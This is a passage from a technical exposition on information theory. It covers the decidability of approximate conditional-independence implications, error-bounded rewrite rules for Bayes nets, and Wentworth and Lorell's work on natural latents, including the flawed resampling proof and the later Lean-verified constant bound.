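Every implication that holds with a finite factor also holds exactly, but some exact implications have no finite factor, so the undecidability of exact implication does not automatically carry over to approximate implication. Li's encoding also relies on premises that hold exactly, because only then must the values follow the laws of addition.

*On the recognition problem for limits of entropy functions* (Yashfe, 2025) extends undecidability to limits by proving that no algorithm can decide whether a given list of whole numbers is an almost-entropic vector. The proof uses a version of Desargues' theorem from projective geometry in place of exact addition. Variables with an entropy of 1 act as points, and three points lie on a line if their joint entropy is 2. The theorem requires a new variable where certain lines meet, and the Ahlswede–Körner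 lemma provides it, as it did for the common part W.

A matroid can be described by statements about which sets of variables are independent and which variables are determined by others. If the matroid is connected (it doesn't split into unrelated parts), any polymatroid that satisfies these statements is a multiple of it. The statements therefore force all variables to be constant in every almost-entropic vector that satisfies them exactly when the matroid is not almost-entropic.

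Yashfe concludes that approximate independence implication is undecidable. By Kenig and Suciu's theorem, this means no algorithm can decide which implications have a bound with an arbitrarily small error term. This doesn't settle which implications have a linear bound, because the power-cut implication holds for all almost-entropic vectors but has no linear bound with a finite factor.

Checking a bound with given coefficients, such as I(τ) ≤ 2·(I(σ₁) + I(σ₂)), is a different problem because the bound is a single linear inequality without conditions. *Decision Problems in Information Theory* (2020) listed the decidability of such inequalities as open. Li's 2022 theorem covers only conditional inequalities, where one linear inequality has to follow from another, and Yashfe's theorem is about recognising vectors. *Attacking Diophantus* (September 2026) still describes a closely related question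 about information inequalities as unresolved. That question is equivalent to a case of an old database problem, deciding whether one query always returns at least as many rows as another, counting duplicates. No proof either way seems to have appeared since.

No general algorithm is known for finding the best factor either, and none of these theorems rules one out. If we had an algorithm for checking inequalities with given coefficients, we could try λ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until one worked, then narrow the range. But if no finite factor existed, the doubling would never stop.

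```
question                                        status in late 2026   search that always succeeds
does the exact implication hold?                undecidable           for a counterexample, if it is false
does it hold for all almost-entropic vectors?   undecidable           none known
does the bound hold for a given λ?              open                  for a counterexample, if it is false
what is the smallest λ?                         open                  for lower bounds that approach it
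```

### Searching for a proof and a counterexample

A practical approach is to search for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. The proof search can start with the two-row test, which quickly rejects many false implications. It can then move on to a prover for Shannon's inequalities, and after that to inequalities beyond Shannon's. The proof search may run forever even if the implication is true. The counterexample search will eventually stop if the implication is false, provided it covers every alphabet size. But there is no general formula for when to give up, because a computable limit on the size of the smallest counterexample would make the problem decidable.

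For approximate implication, a numerical search can adjust the probabilities to maximise the ratio of the conclusion's error to the premises' total error. Any distribution with a ratio above λ refutes the bound with factor λ, and small rounding errors don't matter if the ratio is clearly above λ. An optimiser can get stuck, so it helps to start from structured examples too, such as coin tosses with their parities or sums in modular arithmetic. Only a systematic search that keeps adding values and refining the probabilities is certain to approach the best factor.

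A large ratio does not refute the exact implication. In the power-cut example, the ratio grows without limit even though the exact implication is true. A probability distribution can refute an exact implication only if the premises' errors are exactly zero. If the optimiser's probabilities are close to simple fractions, we can round them and check the premises by exact arithmetic.

Sometimes the two searches arrive at the same factor. In the office example with the premise C ⟂ D | AB, the proof gives a factor of 2 and a distribution reaches it.

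## Which Bayes-net rewrite rules keep their errors bounded

No algorithm can decide in every case what two directed graphs together imply, but a few simple rules cover many useful cases. Wentworth and David Lorell use such rules to prove theorems about natural latents, which are hidden variables that must appear in some form in any model that fully explains the same data. Each rule has an error bound, so a proof built from these rules also bounds the error of its conclusion.

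### Natural latents

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it in two batches of 1,000. One coin lands heads 40% of the time and the other 60%. The observables are the two batches, X₁ and X₂. A latent is any further variable that has a joint distribution with the observables, such as which coin it was. This latent has two useful properties:

- Mediation: the latent makes the observables independent. For someone who knows which coin it is, one batch doesn't help to predict the other.
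- Redundancy: each observable alone tells almost all that the other tells about the latent. Whichever coin lands more heads than tails is almost certainly the 60% coin, and the chance that a batch points to the wrong coin is less than one in a billion.

A natural latent has both properties, and there are two versions of the definition. For a latent Λ, the errors are

```
mediation                      I(X₁;X₂|Λ)
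redundancy (stochastic)        I(Λ;X₂|X₁)   and   I(Λ;X₁|X₂)
redundancy (deterministic)     H(Λ|X₁)      and   H(Λ|X₂)
```

The deterministic version is stricter because each observable alone must nearly determine Λ. A stochastic natural latent may also contain unrelated randomness, such as a die roll that has nothing to do with the coin. With more than two observables, mediation means they are jointly independent given Λ. Stochastic redundancy then means leaving out any one observable loses almost no information about Λ, and deterministic redundancy still means each one alone nearly determines Λ.

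Many latents have only one of the two properties. Suppose the coin's probability of heads is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The batches are exactly independent given this probability, but the second batch adds about half a bit of information about it beyond what the first provides. Another possible latent is whether heads or tails had the majority in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch can usually guess this majority, and Wentworth calculates that only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it remain. But the majority does not mediate, because the batches still share about 2.9 bits of information given the majority.

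Wentworth and Lorell prove theorems about such latents by drawing each assumption as a Bayes net and rewriting the graphs step by step. A commenter on *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* had earlier proved their main theorem from the graphoid rules instead, which took two or three days and gave weaker bounds.

### Rewriting a single graph

If one graph implies another, the implied graph's error is no larger, by the projection argument. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* lists four uses of this Bookkeeping Rule:

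- Add an arrow, as long as it creates no loop.
- Merge two nodes into one that inherits all their arrows, again without creating a loop. In the music-lesson graph, merging the teacher's illness with the student's removes the 0.0108 bits of error due to infection, because the new graph makes no claim about how the two are related.
- Read off an independence by d-separation.
- Reorder a complete group, which is a set of nodes with an arrow between every two of them.

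The last rule was wrong as first published. In A → B ← C, the nodes A and B form a complete group, so the rule allowed reversing the arrow between them, which gives C → B → A. If A and C are independent coin tosses and B records whether they differ, the original graph fits exactly and the new one has an error of one bit. After a reader helped find the mistake, Wentworth noted that the rule still holds if no arrows enter the group from outside. More generally, it holds if all members of the group have the same parents outside it, because the group's terms then multiply to P(group | outside parents) however its nodes are ordered.

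A chain can be re-rooted so that all arrows lead away from any one of its variables. The graph X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, for instance, is equivalent to X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ → X₄. In Wentworth's example, the variables are the states of a widget after each step on an assembly line. Faults build up from one step to the next, but someone who inspects the widget after step 3 can also reason backwards to steps 2 and 1. The error is the same for every root because moving the root from X₂ to X₃, say, only replaces P(x₂)·P(x₃|x₂) with P(x₃)·P(x₂|x₃), and both equal P(x₂,x₃). The same argument works for any tree.

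Factorization transfer starts from a second distribution Q that fits a graph exactly. If D(P‖Q) is at most ε, then P fits the same graph to within ε, because the product of P's own conditional distributions along the graph is at least as close to P as Q is. The bound can be loose because the divergence also includes differences between P and Q that have no bearing on independence. For example, suppose ten coin tosses are independent under both distributions, but the probability of heads is 60% under P and 50% under Q. The divergence is 0.29 bits, although P's error on the graph without arrows is zero.

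### Does adding an arrow break equivalence?

Readers of the post have worried about the rule for adding arrows because it doesn't preserve Markov equivalence. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences, which requires them to connect the same pairs of nodes. A graph with an extra arrow is therefore never equivalent to the original, so some distribution fits one graph but not the other.

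This is true, but any such distribution fits the larger graph and not the smaller one. Suppose that P fits the original graph, and we add an arrow from Xⱼ to Xₖ. The original graph already implies

```
P(xₖ | parents) = P(xₖ | parents, xⱼ)
```

so the products along the two graphs are equal and P fits the new graph as well. A proof needs only this direction. It starts with a graph that P fits, and each step has to lead to another graph that P fits.

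Once an arrow has been added, no rule allows deleting it. In the lesson example, deleting the added arrow from the flu outbreak to the lesson would raise the error by 0.0367 bits, and the larger graph's error does not limit that increase.

### The Frankenstein rule

A distribution P can fit several graphs that are not equivalent, and the Frankenstein rule combines such graphs into a new one. For each node, the new graph takes all the incoming arrows from one chosen original. P also fits the new graph if the variables can be put in a single order such that no arrow in any of the originals leads from a later variable to an earlier one.

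The proof compares the graphs node by node:

1. Fix an order X₁, …, Xₙ that respects all the original graphs. The error of graph j is then the sum of its basis errors, with one term I(Xᵢ; earlier non-parents | parents) for each node.
2. Each term depends only on which variables come before Xᵢ and which of them are its parents. The shared order fixes the former. If the new graph takes the arrows into Xᵢ from graph j, the parents are also the same, so the node has the same error in both graphs.
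3. The error of the new graph is therefore the sum of the terms for the chosen arrows, with exactly one term per node.
4. All the terms are non-negative, so this sum is at most the total error of the original graphs.

For two graphs, Step 4 gives the simple bound ε₁ + ε₂. Step 3 gives a much tighter bound if the errors at the individual nodes are known.

For example, suppose a friend of the music teacher draws a second graph for the lessons. The friend adds an arrow from T to S because the teacher and the student infect each other, and an arrow from F to L because the teacher cancels lessons as a precaution. The friend sees no connection between the lessons and the neighbour's naps, so N has no arrows. In both graphs, every arrow points forward in the order F, T, S, L, N.

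```

error at S    at L      at N      total
original graph                               0.0108      0.0367    0.0037    0.0512
friend's graph                               0           0         0.639     0.639
S and L from the friend, N from original     0           0         0.0037    0.0037
S and L from original, N from the friend     0.0108      0.0367    0.639     0.687
```

The simple bound is 0.69 bits for every combination, which is almost exact for the worst combination but nearly 200 times too large for the best.

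All the graphs have to contain the same variables. If a graph leaves some out, we can put them at the end of the order and give each one arrows from every variable before it. The added nodes have no error because each has all earlier variables as parents.

### Joint independence, stitching and copies

Under the joint independence rule, if each variable Xᵢ is independent of all the others together to within an error εᵢ, then the n variables are jointly independent to within ε₁ + … + εₙ. To derive this from the Frankenstein rule, we draw one graph for each variable, with no arrows at that variable and arrows between all the others. Because the others are all connected, we can use the same variable order in every graph. The new graph then takes each variable from the graph drawn for it, where it has no parents.

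A reader commenting on *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* points out that each graph contributes only one term to the joint error, I(Xᵢ; earlier variables), which is at most εᵢ. This term is zero for the first variable, so putting the variable with the largest error first removes that error from the sum. The resulting bound is the best possible of its kind, because it is exact when the variables are n copies of one fair coin toss, where each εᵢ is one bit and the joint error is n − 1 bits.

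Stitching combines two graphs over different sets of variables that overlap. Suppose an engineer has one graph for the inside of a thermostat and another for the house, and both contain the thermometer reading and the heating switch. Let X be the variables only in the thermostat's graph, Z those only in the house's, and Y the shared ones. The engineer can combine the graphs if X ⟂ Z | Y, some ordering of the variables respects both graphs, and no shared variable has parents outside Y in both. The last condition holds here because the reading depends on the temperature in the house and the switch depends on the inside of the thermostat. In the combined graph, variables in X and Z keep their parents. A shared variable takes its parents from the graph that gives it a parent outside Y, or from either graph if neither does.

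The error of the combined graph is at most ε_XY + ε_ZY + I(X;Z|Y), where ε_XY and ε_ZY are the errors of the two original graphs. The distribution P(x,y)·P(z,y)/P(y) has a divergence of I(X;Z|Y) from P, and replacing P(x,y) and P(z,y) with the products along their graphs adds ε_XY and ε_ZY. The result contains two terms for each shared variable, one from each graph, and the combined graph needs only one. The unused terms multiply to a distribution over Y. Its divergence from the true distribution of Y is a non-negative part of the total, so removing these terms cannot increase the error.

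Wentworth's 2025 paper adds the Dangly Bit Lemma. It uses the graph Y ← X → Y, in which the same variable appears twice, to represent the claim that X determines Y. The graph's error is I(Y;Y|X) = H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The lemma allows attaching another copy of Y to X in any graph that contains X, which adds at most H(Y|X) to the error because the new node's error, I(Y; all other variables | X), can't exceed H(Y|X).

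### Why the graphs must share an order

Without a shared order, the Frankenstein rule would prove false statements even from exact premises. Any distribution of two variables fits both X → Y and Y → X. X has no parents in the first graph and Y has none in the second, so combining these parent sets would give a graph without arrows. If X and Y are copies of one fair coin toss, this graph has an error of one bit. The proof fails because X comes first in one order and Y in the other, so the terms in step 1 don't refer to the same earlier variables.

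The same condition keeps out the intersection rule. Its premises, A ⟂ B | C and A ⟂ C | B, correspond to the graphs A → C → B and A → B → C, which share no order. We can redraw them so that both respect the order B, C, A:

```
A ⟂ B | C          B → C → A
A ⟂ C | B          C ← B → A
```

But now A has a parent in both graphs, so the rules cannot derive A ⟂ BC. This is fortunate, because no multiple of the premises' errors bounds the error of that conclusion.

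This matters for natural latents because the two stochastic redundancy conditions, Λ ⟂ X₂ | X₁ and Λ ⟂ X₁ | X₂, are the premises of the intersection rule. In the example with the two coins, the rule would imply that the tosses give no information about which coin was used.

```
rule                       what it needs                              bound on the error
add an arrow               one graph, no loop                         ε
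merge nodes                one graph, no loop                         ε
d-separation               one graph                                  ε
reorder a complete group   same parents outside the group             ε (unchanged)
re-root a chain or tree    one graph                                  ε (unchanged)
factorization transfer     Q fits the graph exactly                   D(P‖Q)
joint independence         each variable independent of the rest      sum of the εᵢ, without the largest
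Frankenstein               same variables, shared order               chosen node errors, at most ε₁ + ε₂ + …
stitching                  shared order, X ⟂ Z | Y                    ε_XY + ε_ZY + I(X;Z|Y)
Dangly Bit Lemma           X nearly determines Y                      ε + H(Y|X)
intersection               A ⟂ B | C and A ⟂ C | B                    none
```

### Mediators and redundant latents

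The main theorem about natural latents is that if a latent M satisfies mediation and another latent R satisfies stochastic redundancy over the same observables, then R is nearly independent of the observables given M. M therefore already contains nearly all the information that R provides about them. Intuitively, anything that can be learned from each observable is shared between them, and M must include whatever they share because they are independent given M.

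The theorem also needs M and R to be independent given the observables, and can fail without this condition. For example, let X₁, X₂ and M be independent coin tosses, and let R record whether M and X₁ differ. Mediation and redundancy hold exactly, but anyone who knows M can work out X₁ from R. The condition holds automatically if R is a function of the observables. Otherwise, one can make it hold by redrawing R from its distribution given the observables.

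For a numerical example, let M be the exact probability of heads of the coin that could have any bias, and let R be the majority in the first batch. The four premises and their errors are

```
m  = I(X₁;X₂|M)       mediation                              0
r₁ = I(R;X₁|X₂)       redundancy                             0.058
r₂ = I(R;X₂|X₁)       redundancy                             0
s  = I(M;R|X₁X₂)      latents related only through the data  0
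```

Here r₂ is zero because the first batch determines its own majority. The proof then rewrites the graphs:

```

bound                  coin
1.  X₁ ← M → X₂                premise                    m                      0
2.  X₁ → X₂ → R                premise                    r₁                     0.058
3.  X₂ → X₁ → R                premise                    r₂                     0
4.  M ← X₁X₂ → R               premise                    s                      0
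5.  X₁ ← M → X₂ → R            stitching 1, 2 and 4       m + r₁ + s             0.058
6.  X₁ ← M → X₂ ← R → M        bookkeeping from 5         m + r₁ + s             0.058
7.  X₂ ← M → X₁ ← R → M        the same from 1, 3 and 4   m + r₂ + s             0
8.  R → M,  M → X₁,  M → X₂    Frankenstein from 6 and 7  2m + r₁ + r₂ + 2s      0.058
9.  R ⟂ X₁X₂ | M               d-separation from 8        2m + r₁ + r₂ + 2s      0.058
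```

In line 5, X₁ and X₂ are the shared variables. Both have M as a parent in line 1, so they take their arrows from there, and R takes its arrow from line 2. Line 6 first adds an arrow from M to R. M, X₂ and R then form a complete group with no arrows from outside, so we can reorder it to start with R. M is the only parent of X₁ in line 6 and of X₂ in line 7. Both graphs are consistent with the order R, M, X₁, X₂, so line 8 can take X₁ from line 6 and X₂ from line 7.

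The majority and the tosses therefore share at most 0.058 bits of information given the coin's exact bias. The actual value, about 0.041 bits, is smaller than r₁ because the majority is easier to predict from the exact bias than from an estimate based on another batch.

An earlier version of the paper by Wentworth states the bound as 2(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃), where ε₂ is the larger of the two redundancy errors. For the coin this is 0.12 bits, twice as much, because it counts r₂ as if it were as large as r₁. With n observables, the proof needs n stitched graphs and the factor 2 becomes n. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping the observables, such as by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two halves of 500. But grouping doesn't always help. If R is the exact bias of the coin, the redundancy errors total about 0.72 bits for 2,000 single tosses and about one bit for the two batches.

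### The same theorem without graphs

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem with the chain rule instead of graphs. For two observables, this approach also leads to a slightly better bound. The chain rule first shows that learning M can't make X₁ much more informative about R:

```
I(R;X₁|X₂M) ≤ I(R;X₁M|X₂) = I(R;X₁|X₂) + I(R;M|X₁X₂) = r₁ + s
```

The same holds with X₁ and X₂ exchanged. Then

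```
I(R;X₁X₂|M) = I(R;X₁|M) + I(R;X₂|X₁M)
            ≤ I(X₁;RX₂|M) + I(R;X₂|X₁M)
            = I(X₁;X₂|M) + I(R;X₁|X₂M) + I(R;X₂|X₁M)
            ≤ m + r₁ + r₂ + 2s
```

The mediation error now counts only once. If s is zero, the factor is 1.

The coefficient 2 on s is harder to remove. Writing out the entropies gives

```
I(R;X₁X₂|M) = r₁ + r₂ + s + [ I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;X₂|R) − I(M;R) ]
```

The bound m + r₁ + r₂ + s would therefore hold exactly when the bracket is at most I(X₁;X₂|M). This is the Ingleton inequality, which some distributions violate, including the one in the power-cut example. There, M is whether there is a power cut, R is whether it is night, and X₁ and X₂ are the sundial and the street lamp. With ε = 0.01, the premises' errors sum to 0.990 bits and the conclusion's error is one bit. Shannon's inequalities alone can't prove a coefficient below 2, because the polymatroid from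 the failed linear program satisfies them with m = r₁ = r₂ = 0, s = 1 and a conclusion of 2.

If R satisfies the deterministic version of redundancy, the condition on s is unnecessary and the proof is shorter. Start with X₁ ← M → X₂ and use the Dangly Bit Lemma twice, to attach one copy of R to each observable:

```
R ← X₁ ← M → X₂ → R          error at most  I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)
```

M separates the two copies of R, so d-separation gives the same bound on I(R;R|M), which equals H(R|M). This is the inequality from the earlier proof that if X and Y each nearly determine R and are nearly independent given M, then M nearly determines R. For the coin, the bound is again 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines the majority exactly and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it.

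## Natural-latent theorems that do and do not carry over

The theorem about mediators is simplest when the redundant latent is deterministic. But many useful latents are only stochastic, because neither observable alone fixes their value. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that if a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose errors are not much larger. When the conditions hold exactly, the proof takes a few lines. The approximate version was an open problem until August 2026, and the first published proof of it was wrong.

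For two observables, the total errors of a stochastic latent Λ and a deterministic latent Γ are

```
S(Λ) = I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁)
D(Γ) = I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁)    + H(Γ|X₂)
```

The question is whether there is a constant C such that, for every distribution and every Λ, some function Γ of the observables has D(Γ) ≤ C·S(Λ).

### The exact case

In the earlier example of the two light-bulb factories, let X₁ be a bulb's batch and X₂ the colour of its box. Suppose that each factory has two packing machines and sends every bulb to one of them at random. The machine is an exact stochastic natural latent. It reveals the factory, and batch and colour are independent given the factory. Someone who knows either the batch or the colour also learns nothing more about the machine from the other. But the machine isn't a deterministic natural latent, because the batch leaves one bit of uncertainty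 about it. If we use the factory as the latent instead, all the errors are zero.

This always works when S(Λ) = 0:

1. The two redundancy conditions are the premises of the intersection rule. They therefore give a common part W that X₁ and X₂ each determine, such that Λ is independent of both observables given W.
2. Because of this independence, adding Λ to the condition changes nothing: I(X₁;X₂|W) = I(X₁;X₂|ΛW).
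3. W is a function of X₁, so weak union gives I(X₁;X₂|ΛW) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.

W therefore mediates, and D(W) = 0. In a table of the joint probabilities of X₁ and X₂, each value of W corresponds to a separate block, and the observables are independent within each block. Λ is the block label plus unrelated noise, as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) explains.

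*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) restates the condition in terms of Wyner's common information, which is the least information about the observables that an exact mediator can carry. Wyner's common information is at least I(X₁;X₂), which is at least the entropy of W. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal, as they are for the bulbs, at one bit each. For a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, Wyner's common information is 0.87 bits, I(X₁;X₂) is 0.53 bits and the entropy of W is 0.

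Steps 2 and 3 survive small errors, but step 1 does not. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ copies it, except that 1% of the time a fresh coin toss replaces the copy. As with the bulbs packed in the wrong factory's boxes, this noise makes W constant, which gives it a mediation error of 0.955 bits. X₁ itself is a good deterministic latent, with a total error of 0.045 bits, but the exact proof doesn't show this. The rewrite rules can't replace step 1 either, because they exclude the intersection rule.

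### How much noise to throw away

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell's *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for a proof of the approximate version. A commenter imagined a coin with its bias printed on a label. The commenter proposed keeping only the first binary digit as a deterministic latent, because the last digits can't be inferred from the tosses. But dropping digits raises the mediation error. For the earlier coin, which could have any bias, the first digit mediates as badly as the majority did.

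An identity in *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) describes the trade-off. For any latent and any distribution, the chain rule gives

```
I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)
```

An exact mediator pays, in redundancy error, for everything it tells about the observables beyond what they tell about each other. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the best possible errors are known exactly. One can choose any q between 0 and ρ and get

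```
mediation error            −½·log₂(1 − q²)
each redundancy error       ½·log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + q))
```

As ρ approaches 1 and the two variables agree more closely, an exact mediator (q = 0) still has a redundancy error of half a bit on each side. The smallest total error is about 0.62 bits, at q = 1/2, where each of the three errors is 0.21 bits.

Two long batches of tosses behave much like such a pair, and the coin's exact bias has the predicted half bit of error on each side. For a deterministic latent, we can use the interval that contains the first batch's fraction of heads. Narrowing the intervals reduces the information the batches share once the interval is known, but makes the interval harder to guess from the second batch. With 1,000 tosses per batch, the best compromise is about twenty intervals, each about 8 percentage points wide near 50% and narrower towards the ends. The second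 batch then leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the interval, and the batches share 0.53 bits given the interval. The total of 1.25 bits is twice the best total for a stochastic latent.

### The proof of August 2025

The first attempt at a general proof used resampling. It replaces a latent Λ with a new latent Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone. By construction, I(Λ′;X₁|X₂) = 0. If Λ is nearly redundant, X₁ and X₂ give nearly the same information about it, so the other redundancy error, I(Λ′;X₂|X₁), should also stay small. Wentworth and Lorell stated this as a theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025): if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε and all probabilities are positive, then I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) ≤ 9ε.

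Their argument had three steps:

1. Show Λ only with some small probability and a blank otherwise. This multiplies all the errors by the same number, so it's enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
2. For distributions that are very close together, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about twice the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes, which is a squared Euclidean distance.
3. Euclidean distances obey the triangle inequality. A path of three legs, each of length at most √ε in suitable units, connects the two distributions that the conclusion compares. Their distance is at most 3√ε, and its square is 9ε.

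The proof of the main claim then started from the resampled latent and improved it until no error could be reduced without increasing another. According to the second half of the proof, any two values of such an optimal latent either never occur with the same value of X₂ or imply exactly the same distribution for X₂. Merging the values that imply the same distribution would give a function of X₂ with no larger errors.

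### Why resampling fails

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in step 2 of the proof after working for about 20 hours to tighten its constant. The approximation requires P/Q to be close to 1 for every outcome. Showing a blank most of the time shrinks P and Q by the same factor for every other outcome, so their ratio doesn't change. If an outcome has probability 0.1z under P and 0.0001z under Q, the true divergence is about 3.2 times the approximation, however small z is.

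In their first counterexample, the new error was more than 10 times the larger of the two old errors. Follow-up work gave families of distributions in which this ratio grows without limit, so no constant could replace the 9. Those examples have several parameters and probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, but a simpler example shows the same effect.

Suppose X₁ records whether there is a fire in a building on a given day, and X₂ whether the alarm rings. A fire has probability c and always sets off the alarm. A false alarm also has probability c. Let Λ = X₁. The mediation error and I(Λ;X₂|X₁) are then zero. The only nonzero error is I(Λ;X₁|X₂), which is 2c bits, because the alarm rings with probability 2c and leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether there is a fire.

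To resample Λ from the alarm, we toss a fair coin whenever the alarm rings and set Λ′ to "fire" if the coin lands heads. If the alarm doesn't ring, Λ′ is "no fire". Given that there is no fire, Λ′ = "fire" has probability about c/2 and proves that the alarm rang, so observing it gives about log₂(1/c) bits of information.

```
c          error before    error after    ratio
10⁻³       2.0 × 10⁻³      5.2 × 10⁻³      2.6
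10⁻⁶       2.0 × 10⁻⁶      1.0 × 10⁻⁵      5.1
10⁻¹²      2.0 × 10⁻¹²     2.0 × 10⁻¹¹    10.1
```

The ratio is about ¼·log₂(1/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0. The theorem assumed positive probabilities, but we can satisfy that assumption by giving the impossible combinations small positive probabilities, which changes the numbers as little as we like.

The trouble comes from a change in what one averages over. In the original distribution, a false alarm never goes together with Λ = "fire", so the original errors give this combination no weight. After resampling it has probability c/2. A weaker statement that keeps the average under the original distribution is true. Wentworth and Lorell proved it in the discussion of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Let R be the distribution we get by redrawing X₁ given X₂ and then Λ given the new X₁, while leaving the actual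 observables in place. Then

```
D(P‖R) ≤ I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)
```

The proof uses an intermediate distribution S, in which Λ is redrawn from X₂ alone. Then D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). The first term is I(Λ;X₁|X₂), and the second is at most I(Λ;X₂|X₁), because averaging two sets of distributions in the same way can't increase the divergence between them. This bounds how far the resampled distribution is from the original, but it doesn't bound the errors of the resampled latent.

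The counterexamples refuted the resampling theorem but not the main claim. In the fire example, Λ is already a deterministic latent with the same total error of 2c bits. But Wentworth's September 2025 paper on natural latents relied on the new proof to show that using only deterministic latents was no real restriction, so he had to add a note that the proof had a fatal flaw.

### A version for the Jensen–Shannon divergence

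In October 2025, Lorell showed that resampling works if the errors are measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their midpoint. Gao and Wang also used this measure because of its triangle inequality. With this change, step 3 of the failed proof no longer depends on step 2.

Let e₁, e₂ and eₘ be the Jensen–Shannon divergences from P to the distributions that satisfy Λ ⟂ X₂ | X₁, Λ ⟂ X₁ | X₂ and X₁ ⟂ X₂ | Λ respectively, each built from P's own conditionals. If we resample Λ from X₁, the new errors are

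```
new e₁  =  0
new e₂  ≤  (2√e₁ + √e₂)²
new eₘ  ≤  (2√e₁ + √eₘ)²
```

Both bounds are at most 5·(e₁ + e₂ + eₘ). For the new e₂, the path goes from the resampled distribution to the original (√e₁), then to the distribution in which Λ depends on X₂ alone (√e₂), and then to the distribution in which the new latent depends on X₂ alone. The last step is at most √e₁ because it is the difference from the first step, averaged over X₁.

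In the fire example, the Jensen–Shannon error is about 0.62c bits before resampling and 0.56c after it. It stays about the same size because Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two. If an outcome has probability 1/2 under one distribution and almost zero under the other, its probability under the midpoint is still about 1/4, so no logarithm becomes large.

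However, the rest of the theory doesn't apply directly to errors measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence has no chain rule like the one for mutual information, so errors from different steps don't simply add up. Converting the result back to mutual information fails too, since the fire example has a Jensen–Shannon error of 0.56c and a mutual information that is larger by a factor of order log₂(1/c). Lorell's theorem also covers only resampling and doesn't produce a deterministic latent.

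### Searching for a counterexample

Gillen and Harwood then looked for a proof or a counterexample to the main claim. Three deterministic latents are always available. A constant has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), a copy of X₁ has H(X₁|X₂), and a copy of X₂ has H(X₂|X₁). *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* also notes that any function of the two observables has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂), because once X₁ is known, any remaining uncertainty about the function comes from X₂.

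In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that the best deterministic total error had never been more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic total. Two fair bits that disagree about 11% of the time give this ratio. The bits share half a bit of information, and each leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the other, so a constant and a copy of either bit both have a total error of 0.5 bits. A stochastic latent that equals the bits' common value with 95% probability when they agree, and is a coin toss when they disagree, has a total error of 0.275 bits. Its mediation error is 0.07 bits, and its two redundancy errors are 0.10 bits each.

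For observables with three values each, tens of hours of searching gave ratios of up to about 1.79. A few runs gave larger ratios, but in those the optimiser had stopped at a local optimum and missed the best latent. This happens much more often as the number of values grows, so the evidence for larger observables was weaker.

A stochastic latent can have zero error even when I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁) are all large. A commenter gave an example in which each observable is a string of 2k random bits, with the first k bits the same in both strings and the rest independent. The common bits are an exact natural latent, but all three quantities are k bits. This rules out an obvious plan for a proof, which was to show that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest quantity, so that one of the three simple latents would always be good enough. A proof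 has to use the part that the observables share, which none of the three simple latents isolates.

Harwood and Gillen also tried writing a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. The divergence is convex, so the redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average error of its components. But a proof needs the opposite inequality, and attempts to reverse it introduced factors that grow without limit.

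### The proof of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof that a universal constant exists. For any two observables with finitely many values,

```
min D(Γ)  ≤  1771 · S(Λ)          for every latent Λ
```

where the minimum is over all functions Γ of the pair (X₁, X₂). The constant doesn't depend on the number of values. The theorem also needs no lower limit on the probabilities, and Λ can be any latent at all. Because the observables have finitely many values, there are finitely many ways to group the pairs, so some Γ attains the minimum.

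Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Another researcher had independently formalised the conjecture, and a short addition to Lorell's files proves that version too. Contributors have since lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96. An improved example shows that the constant must be at least 1.948, up from the previous lower bound of about 1.84.

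There is no prose version of the argument. The proof with the constant 698 uses Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product, and the maximal correlation of X₁ and X₂, which is the highest correlation between a function of X₁ and a function of X₂. Maximal correlation is a natural tool because, for finite observables, it equals 1 exactly when they have a non-constant common part. Unlike the common part, it doesn't drop to zero when a little noise connects the blocks. It is 0.99 for the bit that a fresh toss replaces 1% of the time.

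The theorem repairs the gap in Wentworth's paper, but it multiplies the error by a constant. Suppose one agent has a stochastic natural latent with total error s, and another has a mediator M with error m. The first agent can replace the latent with a function Γ whose total error is at most 96s. By the last inequality of the previous section, H(Γ|M) is then at most m + 96s. When m is zero, s must be at most about 0.0001 bits to guarantee that H(Γ|M) is at most 0.01 bits. If the best constant is about 2, as the searches suggest, s could be about fifty times larger.

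The proof is not constructive, so it doesn't identify Γ. For two binary observables, there are only 15 ways to group the four pairs of values, but for two observables with four values each, there are more than ten billion ways to group the 16 pairs.

A later proof, also in Lean, covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. Its first version only gave a Γ that the observables nearly determine when any one of them is missing, but the intended statement was about a deterministic natural latent, which can be determined from each observable alone. The author noticed the gap and extended the proof to cover both conditions.

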